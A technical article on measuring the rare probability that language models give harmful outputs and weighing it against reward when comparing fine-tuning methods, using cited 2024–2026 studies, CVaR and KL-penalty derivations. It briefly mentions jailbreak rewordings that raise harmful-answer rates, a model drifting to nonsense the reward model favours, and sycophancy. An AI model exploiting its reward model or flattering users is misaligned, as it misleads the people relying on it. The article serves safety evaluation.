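# Measuring how often a language model produces bad outputs, and weighing that rate against reward when comparing training methods

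## What is being measured

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and picks each piece by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Nearly all of those answers may be fine, but there is some chance, often a tiny one, of an answer the developer never wanted, such as an insult or working instructions for a crime. Most of the work on carefully measuring that chance in language models dates from 2024 or later.

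Developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further to improve its answers, and they commonly compare the resulting versions by average score. Two versions with the same average can differ in how often they give terrible answers, which matters when a developer has to choose between them.

A model's average score doesn't determine how often it produces bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a case small enough to check. Several methods were used to train DistilGPT2, a small open model, to continue the words "This man is a" inoffensively. All the methods ended with nearly identical average scores, but one left the total probability of a swear word far lower than the others did.

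### A model as a probability distribution

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt (the text a user supplies) and whatever the model has written so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns those scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a prompt $c$ and an output $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

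$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A toy version with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let the prompt be "This man is a", let the output be two tokens long, and let the vocabulary hold only "good", "total" and one swear word. The model starts with "good" 60% of the time, "total" 39.9% of the time and the swear word 0.1% of the time. After "good" the swear word has a probability of 0.0001, and after "total" it has a probability of 0.01. An output is bad if the swear word turns up anywhere in it, which can happen in three ways:

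- The swear word comes first, whatever follows: 0.001.
- "good", then the swear word: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006.
- "total", then the swear word: 0.399 × 0.01 = 0.00399.

The sum is 0.00505, or about one output in 200. Roughly four fifths of it comes from outputs that begin with "total", a harmless word, so checking only the first token would miss most of the risk.

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even an output that the model should never give has some chance of appearing, unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens before it draws. The "temperature" setting also affects that chance. At a temperature of 1 the software draws from these probabilities unchanged, while at 0 it always takes the most likely token, with no randomness.

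Adding up the bad outputs one by one works for two tokens but soon becomes impractical as outputs get longer. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Exact summation is therefore possible only in special cases, and researchers need bounds or estimates for everything else.

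### The judge and the bad-output probability

The judge is whatever decides which outputs count as bad. We write $h(x; c) = 1$ when it classes output $x$ as bad and $0$ when it doesn't. In the swear-word experiment the judge was a word list. In larger experiments Zhao and colleagues used a cut-off on a numerical score. With one scoring model, whose scores ran from about −7 to 7, anything below −5 was bad. They picked the cut-off by reading outputs and set it strictly to avoid counting a lot of harmless nonsense as bad, accepting that it would miss some bad answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also defines the bad event as a score past a threshold. Yang and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule, since some failures, such as an agent's commands deleting important data, have no natural score.

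A judge can also be a trained classifier or another language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier built for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the paper counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Raising that threshold to 1 would lower the measured rate or leave it the same, even though the model hasn't changed. A bad-output rate therefore depends on the judge, and rates from different judges are hard to compare.

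With a judge in hand, the bad-output probability for one prompt is the summed probability of every output the judge classes as bad:

$$P_{\text{bad}}(c) = \sum_{x:\, h(x;c)=1} p(x \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[h(x; c)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average of a value that is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for the rest. Because the sum equals this average, we can estimate it by drawing many outputs and taking the fraction that are bad. Angell and colleagues call this quantity "query-risk", and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

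A deployed model gets many different prompts. If $D$ is the distribution they come from, the averaged bad-output probability is

$$\bar{P}_{\text{bad}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\left[P_{\text{bad}}(c)\right]$$

An average bad-output rate doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts have an average bad-output probability of one in 10,000. One prompt might go wrong 10% of the time and the rest never, or every prompt might go wrong once in 10,000 tries. These cases call for different tests and different fixes. In the first, a tester who picks 100 of the prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing the risky one, and resampling the same 100 won't reveal it. In the second, any prompt will reveal the problem, given tens of thousands of samples. A developer could fix the first case by blocking the risky prompt, but blocking a few prompts would barely reduce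 the risk in the second.

Real models show both patterns at once. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. When they took the model's single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, so most of them had a small probability of a harmful answer that a single sample would almost never reveal.

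The probability also varies sharply between prompts that mean the same thing. The same researchers estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a $5 \times 10^{-12}$ probability of producing a bad output for one request about making a person feel inferior because of their gender. The worst of 25 innocuous rewordings raised it to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. An estimate as small as the first is surely rough, but even if the true value were one in a million, the rewording would have multiplied it by 1,500.

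### What scale does

If a query (a prompt, seen as one of many that users send) has a bad-output probability of $p$, it passes safely with probability $1 - p$. A run of $n$ independent queries all pass safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one bad output is what remains:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in a million queries is about 0.63. The *expected number* of bad outputs, $np$, is 1. People often expect the chance to be 1 as well, and Angell and colleagues give it as approximately 1 in a footnote. The two differ because some runs of a million queries contain more than one bad output. About 37% of runs contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain more. The product $np$ is close to the chance of at least one bad output only when $np$ is well below 1. For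 10,000 queries at the same rate, $np$ is 1% and the exact chance is 0.995%.

For a large service, the expected number of failures is more informative. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day, or once every 35 seconds. Even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen at least once on about nine days out of ten. Traffic has probably grown since then. CTV News reported in summer 2026 that OpenAI counted more than a billion active users across its products.

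Tests before release are far smaller, usually hundreds to thousands of queries according to Jones and colleagues. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure, so a clean result gives almost no information about failures that rare.

The formula above gives every query the same $p$. When query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad output becomes

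$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They find that a few queries with high probabilities often carry much of it, but that many low ones can also add up to a serious total. Go back to the 1,000 prompts and send each of them once. With one risky prompt the chance of a bad output is 10%, and with the risk spread evenly it is 9.5%. So the total harm from ordinary traffic depends mostly on the average, even though finding and fixing the problem depends on how the risk is spread.

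Independence is the weak point in all this. Users retry the same prompt, and they pass around the ones that work.

### Reward, KL divergence and return

The average score in the opening question is usually an average reward. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward $r(c, x)$, which is higher for better outputs. Developers train it on people's preferences between answers.

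Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning uses the reward in a loop. The model samples some outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[(r(c,x) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right]$$

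The gradient term is the direction that raises the probability of output $x$ fastest. The baseline $b$ is typically the average reward of other samples for the same prompt. If the baseline is 1, an output with a reward of 3 gets an upward push of strength 2, and an output with a reward of −4 gets a downward push of strength 5.

Reward models are imperfect, and a model that chases reward alone can end up somewhere silly. By the end of training in the swear-word experiment, DistilGPT2 was completing "This man is a" with phrases like "member member", which the reward model liked and no reader would. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the base model, $p_0$, which is the model as it was before the fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far it has moved:

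$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_0(x \mid c)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's output distribution from the base model's is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model splits evenly between two answers and the fine-tuned model gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats.

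Return is average reward minus a penalty proportional to that divergence:

$$\text{return} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

The coefficient $1/\beta$ sets how heavily the return penalizes divergence from the original model. Zhao and colleagues used 0.2 in one of their larger experiments and 2 in another. A model with an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.37 has a return of 0.93 with the first coefficient and 0.26 with the second. Returns are therefore comparable only under the same reward model and the same coefficient. With a heavy penalty added to the swear-word experiment, the completions went back to phrases like "college professor".

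Researchers compare training methods on two measures, return (average reward) and the probability of a bad output. They look for the Pareto frontier, which is the set of settings that no other setting beats on both measures. Both numbers often come from the same reward model. The average reward is then the mean of the model's scores, and the bad-output probability is the share of scores below a cut-off far down in the tail.

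### Rare outputs and rare prompts

A bad output can be rare because the model fails only occasionally on an ordinary prompt, or because it fails reliably but only on prompts that hardly anyone sends. Yang and colleagues study the first case by holding the prompt fixed and asking how often the model's random sampling leads to failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies only the rare-prompt case. Its models always choose the most likely next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output, and the only randomness is in which prompt is drawn. For such a model, $P_{\text{bad}}(c)$ is either 0 or 1, and the averaged bad-output probability is the share of prompts that produce a bad output.

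An average failure rate of one in a million could describe either kind of rarity, but the dangers differ. If one prompt in a million always fails, an attacker who finds it gets a bad output every time. If instead every prompt fails once in a million draws, no prompt works better than another and the attacker has to keep sampling. Wu and Hilton care about rare prompts because a change in what people send, especially a deliberate one such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), can suddenly make a rare input common. The average probability of a bad output then jumps even though the model hasn't changed.

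Finding a failure is also different from measuring its rate. Red teams, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, can prove that a failure exists, but as Yang and colleagues note, that doesn't establish how often it happens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "rare event estimation", the statistics, from "rare event exploration", the study of what the failures look like.

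## Theory: why average reward hides rare failures, and what removing them should cost

A rare failure barely changes the average reward. Suppose a model's good outputs get a reward of 5 on average, and one output in 10,000 is a failure that gets −10. The average reward is 0.9999 × 5 + 0.0001 × (−10) = 4.9985, so removing every such failure would raise it by only 0.0015.

An ordinary evaluation can't detect a change that small, because rewards vary from one output to the next. If their standard deviation is 2, the average of 500 samples has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of $2/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.09, which is 60 times the failure's effect of 0.0015. Reducing the standard error to half of that effect would take about seven million samples. Counting failures takes far fewer, since 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure.

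The failure would lower the average more if it scored far worse, but a one-in-10,000 failure would have to score about 900 points below a good output to lower the average by 0.09. Reward models don't give scores that extreme. In the larger of Zhao and colleagues' two main experiments, the reward model's scores usually fell between −10 and 10.

Small improvements in the good outputs can also offset the failures. If the good outputs scored 5.1 instead of 5, the model could fail 67 times as often, or about once in 150 outputs, and still have the same average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to safety training that limits only the average harmfulness of a model's answers, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Average reward can hide rare successes too. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian,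 Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with the same average reward can have very different chances of producing a rare, excellent answer.

### Why training has the same blind spot

The REINFORCE update is an average over everything the model could write, which the training software has to estimate from a batch of $N$ sampled outputs:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r(c, x_i) - \bar{r}\right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c)$$

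Here $\bar{r}$ is the baseline, and the sum has one term for each output in the batch. An output that isn't in the batch has no term, so nothing directly lowers its probability, however bad the output is.

An output with probability 0.0001 appears in only about 5% of batches of 500 ($1 - 0.9999^{500}$), the batch size Zhao and colleagues used in their swear-word experiment. Their larger experiments used batches of 250 and 80, which would contain such an output 2.5% and 0.8% of the time.

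When the failure does turn up, it gets a big push, because its reward is 15 points below the average. But the push is so infrequent that it adds up to very little. To see how little, treat each complete output as having a single adjustable score, which the softmax turns into a probability. The average push on an output's score per step is then

$$p(x)\,\left(r(x) - \bar{r}\right)$$

For our failure that is 0.0001 × (−15) = −0.0015, which matches the failure's effect on the average reward. The two values match because the update follows the slope of the average reward, and a failure that barely changes the average also has little effect on its slope.

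Bigger batches would make the update less noisy, but they wouldn't fix this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes idealized training that uses the exact average, so every possible output counts at every step. Even there, the direct push on an output shrinks in proportion to its probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) contains a similar proof for updates based on samples. That paper is about rare correct solutions that a model stops finding during training, but the algebra is the same for rare bad outputs.

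As a result, progress slows down as the failure gets rarer. Take the simplest case, with one good output worth 5 and one bad output worth −10, and let training follow the exact slope continuously. The probability $p$ of the bad output then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -30\,p^2 (1-p)^2$$

When $p$ is small, each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. If going from 1% to 0.1% takes an hour, going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes ten hours, and the next step takes more than four days. Real training is less regular, but in the swear-word experiment, standard methods similarly cut the probability of a swear word quickly at first and then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce bad outputs so that there are always some to make less likely.

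Training is also insensitive to the reward a rare output gets. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently unlikely outputs, training on either one for a limited time gives nearly the same model. They therefore class wrong rewards on unlikely outputs as "benign". That makes sense for average reward, which they study, but models this close can still have very different rates of rare failures. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. Two models could be only 0.001 apart on this measure while one fails once in 10,000 outputs and the other fails 11 times. The proof also covers only a simplified model with a single prompt, and it requires the outputs to be rarer the longer training lasts.

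### How probability falls without sampling

A bad output can become less likely even if it never appears in a batch, partly because probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model gives its best answer 50% of the time, and training raises this to 90% without changing the proportions among the other outputs. The other outputs' total probability falls from 50% to 10%, so a one-in-10,000 failure becomes a one-in-50,000 failure. But a hundredfold reduction achieved this way would require the model to give the same answer 99.5% of the time, which the KL penalty discourages.

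The other reason is generalization. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so making one insult less likely tends to make similar ones less likely too. In the simplified model of Shang and colleagues, a push on one output carries over to another to the extent that their features overlap. Suppose a mild insult has a probability of 0.01 and a reward 10 points below average, and half its features overlap with those of a severe insult that has a probability of 0.0001. The mild insult then contributes a push of 0.01 × (−10) × 0.5 = −0.05 to the severe one, about 33 times the severe insult's own direct push of −0.0015.

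A preliminary test by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence of this in real models. Adding an extra penalty to every output that scored below −3 reduced the number of outputs below −5 more than penalizing only the outputs below −5 did. They suspect that generalization was the reason.

Training against one bad action can also indirectly make another more likely. When training lowers the probability of a very harmful action, the softmax shifts that probability to other actions, and *Gradient Coupling* (2025) shows that a less harmful but still flawed action can gain from this shift. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied REINFORCE to batches of mostly bad outputs and used the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. The least bad outputs scored above the baseline, so training made them more likely, and the model soon learned to give low-reward answers.

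So the sampling argument implies that any change in the rate of a very rare failure is mostly a side effect of changes to other outputs, and that this effect is hard to predict. It doesn't prove that standard training leaves the rate unchanged.

### Averaging only the worst outputs

One fix is to average only the worst outputs. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level $\alpha$ is the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ gets smaller it depends on rarer outputs. The measure comes from finance, where *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) used it to choose investments with a low risk of large losses.

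The exact definition needs some care. Let $q$ be the reward at the edge of the worst fraction, meaning the lowest reward such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs score $q$ or less. It is tempting to average every output that scores $q$ or less, but if many outputs are tied at $q$, that can take in far more than the worst fraction. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that subtracts the surplus. For rewards, it is

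$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha} \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[r \cdot \mathbf{1}\{r \le q\}\right] - q\,\left(P[r \le q] - \alpha\right) \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{r \le q\}$ is 1 when the reward is at most $q$ and 0 otherwise.

If every good output from the earlier model that fails once in 10,000 outputs scores exactly 5, the worst 0.1% is ten outputs in every 10,000. One scores −10 and nine score 5, so the CVaR is 3.5. Averaging every output that scores at most $q$ would instead give 4.9985, because the edge $q$ is 5 and all the outputs would be included. At $\alpha$ = 0.01%, the worst fraction is only the failure, so the CVaR is −10.

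Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without finding $q$ first. In terms of rewards, it is the largest value that the following expression can take for any number $\eta$:

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - r,\, 0)\right]$$

In the example with $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the best choice is $\eta = 5$, which again gives 5 − 1,000 × 0.0001 × 15 = 3.5. Liu, Wu and colleagues use this form to train language models on CVaR directly.

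CVaR and the bad-output probability ignore different things. The bad-output probability depends on how many outputs fall below a fixed cut-off, and it doesn't matter how far below they fall. CVaR depends on how low the scores are within a fixed fraction of outputs, with no cut-off for what counts as bad. They can therefore rank two models differently. Suppose the cut-off is −5 and all outputs other than the bad ones score 5:

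| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 10 in 10,000, each scoring −6 | 8 in 10,000, each scoring −10 |
| Bad-output probability | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| CVaR at $\alpha$ = 0.1% | −6 | −7 |
| Average reward | 4.989 | 4.988 |

Model B fails less often than Model A, but its failures are worse, so it has a lower bad-output probability but a worse CVaR. Their average rewards are almost the same. A third model whose ten worst outputs all scored −4.9 would have a bad-output probability of zero, but its CVaR would be only about one point better than Model A's.

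In finance, the measure closest to the bad-output probability is value at risk, the smallest loss among the worst cases. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) notes that the probability of crossing a threshold corresponds one-to-one with a measure of this kind. Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk doesn't reflect how serious the losses beyond that point are, and the same objection applies to the bad-output probability. The objection matters less if the reward model can't reliably score terrible outputs below merely bad ones, because the information CVaR adds about severity is then mostly noise.

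CVaR has practical drawbacks too. It needs a numerical score, so it adds nothing when the judge's output is only yes or no. It can also depend on very few outputs. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew 50,000 outputs from each trained model and reported CVaR for the worst 0.01%, which is five outputs per model, although they averaged the results over ten training runs.

Averaging over prompts can hide a rare failure, just as averaging over outputs does. Zhao and colleagues pooled the outputs for all prompts and took the worst of the pool, while Liu, Wu and colleagues define CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, only one ever fails, and it does so 10% of the time. With the same rewards of 5 and −10, the pooled CVaR at $\alpha$ = 0.01% is −10, but the average of the per-prompt values is 4.985, because the other 999 prompts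 each score 5.

### The best model for return still fails sometimes

If only average reward mattered, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or share it among several if they tie (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). Such a model would have no bad outputs if the reward model is right, but it would also have almost no variety. The KL penalty in the return prevents this collapse and also changes how much probability the best model gives to bad outputs.

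For a given prompt, the model with the highest possible return is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}$$

This is called the optimal policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Its probabilities are the base model's probabilities $p_0$, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z$, the sum of these products, so that they add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

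The factor $e^{\beta r(x)}$ is never zero, so any output the base model could produce is still possible under $p^*$. Suppose the base model gives a bad output 1% of the time, with rewards of 5 for good outputs and −10 for bad ones, and let the penalty coefficient $1/\beta$ be 10, the value Zhao and colleagues used when they added a KL penalty to the swear-word experiment. The good outputs get a weight of $0.99 \times e^{0.5} = 1.632$ and the bad ones get $0.01 \times e^{-1} = 0.0037$. Dividing by the sum gives the bad outputs a probability of 0.22%. With a coefficient of 2, the optimal policy would produce a bad output about six times in a million.

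To see what happens to models other than $p^*$, we can rewrite the return. The definition of $p^*$ means that $p_0(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)} = Z\,p^*(x)$, so for any model $p$

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{return}(p) &= \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] \\
&= -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}}\right] \\
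&= \frac{1}{\beta} \ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The first term of the last line doesn't depend on $p$, so a model's return is a constant minus $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy $p^*$. The divergence is positive unless the two are identical, so every other model has a lower return than $p^*$.

The optimal model $p^*$ produces a bad output with probability $b$. A model that fails less often than $b$ can't be $p^*$, so it must have a lower return. Zhao and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that a KL penalty forces a tradeoff between return and bad outputs. But the tradeoff applies only below $b$. A model that fails more often than $b$ isn't optimal either, and it could improve on both measures at once.

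Removing bad outputs can lower the return, even though they have the worst rewards. In the example with a coefficient of 10, removing all of them raises the average reward by 0.0337. But it also moves the model further from the base model, which adds 0.0562 to the KL penalty, so the return falls by 0.0225.

### The lowest possible price

To find how much return a model must give up to reach a bad-output probability of $\varepsilon < b$, we look for the model with the smallest KL divergence from $p^*$ among all models that fail with probability $\varepsilon$. By the identity, this model gives up the least return.

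We can split the divergence into parts. One part comes from how much probability the model gives to bad outputs in total, and the others come from how it divides that probability among particular outputs. A standard result called the chain rule, which *seq2cause* (2026) uses for a similar split, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) = {} & \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{b} + (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b} \\
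& + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{bad}} \,\|\, p^*_{\text{bad}}) + (1-\varepsilon)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{good}} \,\|\, p^*_{\text{good}})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p_{\text{bad}}$ and $p_{\text{good}}$ are the model's distributions over outputs given that the output is bad or good, respectively. The two terms on the second line can't be negative, and both are zero if the model keeps $p^*$'s proportions among the bad outputs and among the good ones. The closest model therefore scales all the bad outputs down by one factor and all the good outputs up by another. *Updating Probabilities* gives a general form of this result, based on work by Csiszár in 1975.

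Only the first line is left, and multiplying it by $1/\beta$ gives the smallest possible loss in return:

$$\text{price}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{b} + (1-\varepsilon) \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right]$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this becomes $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1-b)$, which is close to $b/\beta$ when $b$ is small. With $1/\beta = 2$, the prices are:

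| Optimal policy's bad-output probability $b$ | Price of halving it | Price of cutting it tenfold | Price of removing all bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3% | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.99 | 1.39 |

Removing rare failures should barely lower return. If 0.3% of the optimal policy's outputs are bad, removing all of them lowers return by 0.006. The reduction has to be large only when bad outputs make up a large share of the optimal policy's outputs.

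The zero-failure case can be pictured as filtering, which means drawing outputs from $p^*$ until one passes the judge. The outputs that pass keep the same proportions relative to each other, so filtering incurs exactly the loss in the last column. With $b$ = 0.3%, it changes only three answers in 1,000. Filtering is equivalent to conditioning $p^*$ on the output being good. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) includes a proof that conditioning on an event is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the event certain.

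A developer could also make bad outputs rarer by changing the reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) finds that the best policy under a limit on some expected cost has the same form as $p^*$, but with a multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward. If the cost is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, this means deducting a fixed number of points from the reward for every bad output. At the optimum, with $1/\beta = 2$, a deduction of about 4.6 points ($2 \ln 10$) makes a rare failure ten times rarer. During training, however, the deduction has a direct effect only when a bad output appears in a batch, so training can still miss rare failures.

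### What a large measured cost means

Suppose a training method removes nearly all the bad outputs for a prompt where $b$ is 0.3%, and the return falls by 0.5. At most 0.006 of that drop is unavoidable. With almost no bad outputs left, nearly all of the drop must come from the last term of the chain rule, which measures changes among the good outputs. The training may have made acceptable answers vaguer along with the harmful ones, or it may have stopped before finding better weights. When failures are rare, a large drop in return suggests imperfect generalization or optimization, and doesn't show that safety and quality fundamentally conflict.

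In practice, developers compare a new model with another trained model, because nobody has $p^*$. The argument still holds because the comparison model's return is no higher than that of $p^*$, so a model whose return is 0.5 below the comparison model's is at least 0.5 below the optimum.

We can't observe $b$, the optimal policy's share of bad outputs, directly either, but the base model's share is often an upper limit. If the judge is a cut-off on the same reward, every bad output has a lower reward than every good one. The optimal policy shifts probability towards higher rewards, so its share of bad outputs can't be larger than the base model's. If the base model fails on 0.3% of its answers to a prompt and $1/\beta = 2$, the loss from removing bad outputs is therefore at most 0.006 for that prompt. This reasoning doesn't hold for a separate judge such as a word list, because the reward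 model might give higher rewards to outputs that contain some of the listed words.

The calculation is for one prompt, and a low average over many prompts can hide a large loss on a few. If 0.3% of the optimal policy's outputs are bad on every prompt, the average loss from removing them is 0.006. If instead six prompts in 1,000 have a $b$ of 50% and the rest have none, the average loss is 0.008, but the loss on each of those six is 1.39.

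This calculation also assumes that training can reach any probability distribution. A real model has a limited number of weights and, as Korbak and colleagues note, may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. For example, a network may be unable to distinguish some bad outputs from similar-looking good ones, so it can't suppress the bad ones without suppressing the good ones too. Part of the excess over the calculated value is then unavoidable for that network, though a larger or better-trained model might avoid it.

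The other assumption is that the reward model is right. If it gives a harmful answer a high reward, the optimal policy makes that answer more likely, and a judge based on the same reward model won't count it as bad. Such mistakes are hard to find when the outputs are rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) compares two ways of collecting outputs to check a reward model against correct labels, in an experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). About 3% of the model's outputs were bad. Ordinary sampling took more than 14,000 draws to cover every answer, while a method designed to reach rare answers took about 450.

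## Calculating or bounding the probability exactly

When outputs are very short, we can calculate the bad-output probability exactly instead of estimating it. Zhao and colleagues did this in their swear-word experiment, where outputs were at most two tokens long and the judge was a fixed list of bad tokens.

The calculation uses forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network on a piece of text, and it gives the probability of every possible next token at once. One pass on the prompt therefore gives the probabilities of all the bad first tokens. After a harmless first token, one more pass gives the probabilities of all the bad second tokens. If $B$ is the list of bad tokens, the total is

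$$P_{\text{bad}}(c) = \sum_{v \in B} p(v \mid c) + \sum_{u \notin B} p(u \mid c) \sum_{v \in B} p(v \mid c, u)$$

The first term covers outputs that start with a bad token, whatever comes next. The second covers outputs that start with a harmless token $u$ and continue with a bad one. With the toy example's three-word vocabulary, the same sum gave 0.00505.

DistilGPT2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the two-token sum takes one pass on the prompt and one for nearly every token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 passes. That took little enough compute to repeat during training, so Zhao and colleagues could track the probability of a swear word without sampling noise. A third token would require a pass for nearly every pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion, and a fourth would require about 127 trillion. At 10,000 passes a second, the two-token sum would take five seconds, the three-token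 sum three days, and the four-token sum 400 years.

Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, had already studied the general problem of finding the probability that the next $K$ items in a sequence meet some condition, such as one word appearing before another. The swear-word sum adds two such probabilities: that the first bad token comes at step one, and that it comes at step two. Finding the exact probability that a given token first appears at step $K$ takes on the order of $(V-1)^{K-1}$ passes through the model, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

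Simpler models avoid this rapid growth in computation. If the next token depended only on the one before it, outputs that had reached the same token could share one calculation, and computation would grow only in proportion to the length. But a language model's next token depends on all the text so far, so every branch needs its own pass through the model.

Another option is to trim the vocabulary. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most probable tokens at each step, because they found that models usually choose from a small number of them. They then apply model checking, a software verification technique that works through the possible runs of a system. With ten tokens per step, there are only 100,000 outputs of five tokens. The answer is exact for the trimmed model, but the discarded tokens may be the ones that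 lead to rare failures. In the toy example, keeping only the two most likely first tokens would discard the swear word.

### The probability of one particular output

Calculating the probability of one exact text is much faster than generating a text. A model needs a separate pass for each token it writes, but a single pass over an existing text gives the probability of every token, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text.

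*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure how readily models reproduce passages from their training data, which can violate copyright or privacy. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B continues with the book's exact words 14.3% of the time.

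That figure is only a lower bound on how often the model copies the passage. Two continuations that differ slightly from the book have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the probability of an exact or near copy is at least 35.8%. Adding up the probabilities of every near copy is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens.

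The gap is likely to be much wider for harmful answers, since a model can word the same instructions in very many ways. Even a fairly predictable 100-token text, in which each token has a probability of one half, has a total probability of only about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A model could produce any particular wording of harmful instructions that rarely and still give harmful instructions 1% of the time.

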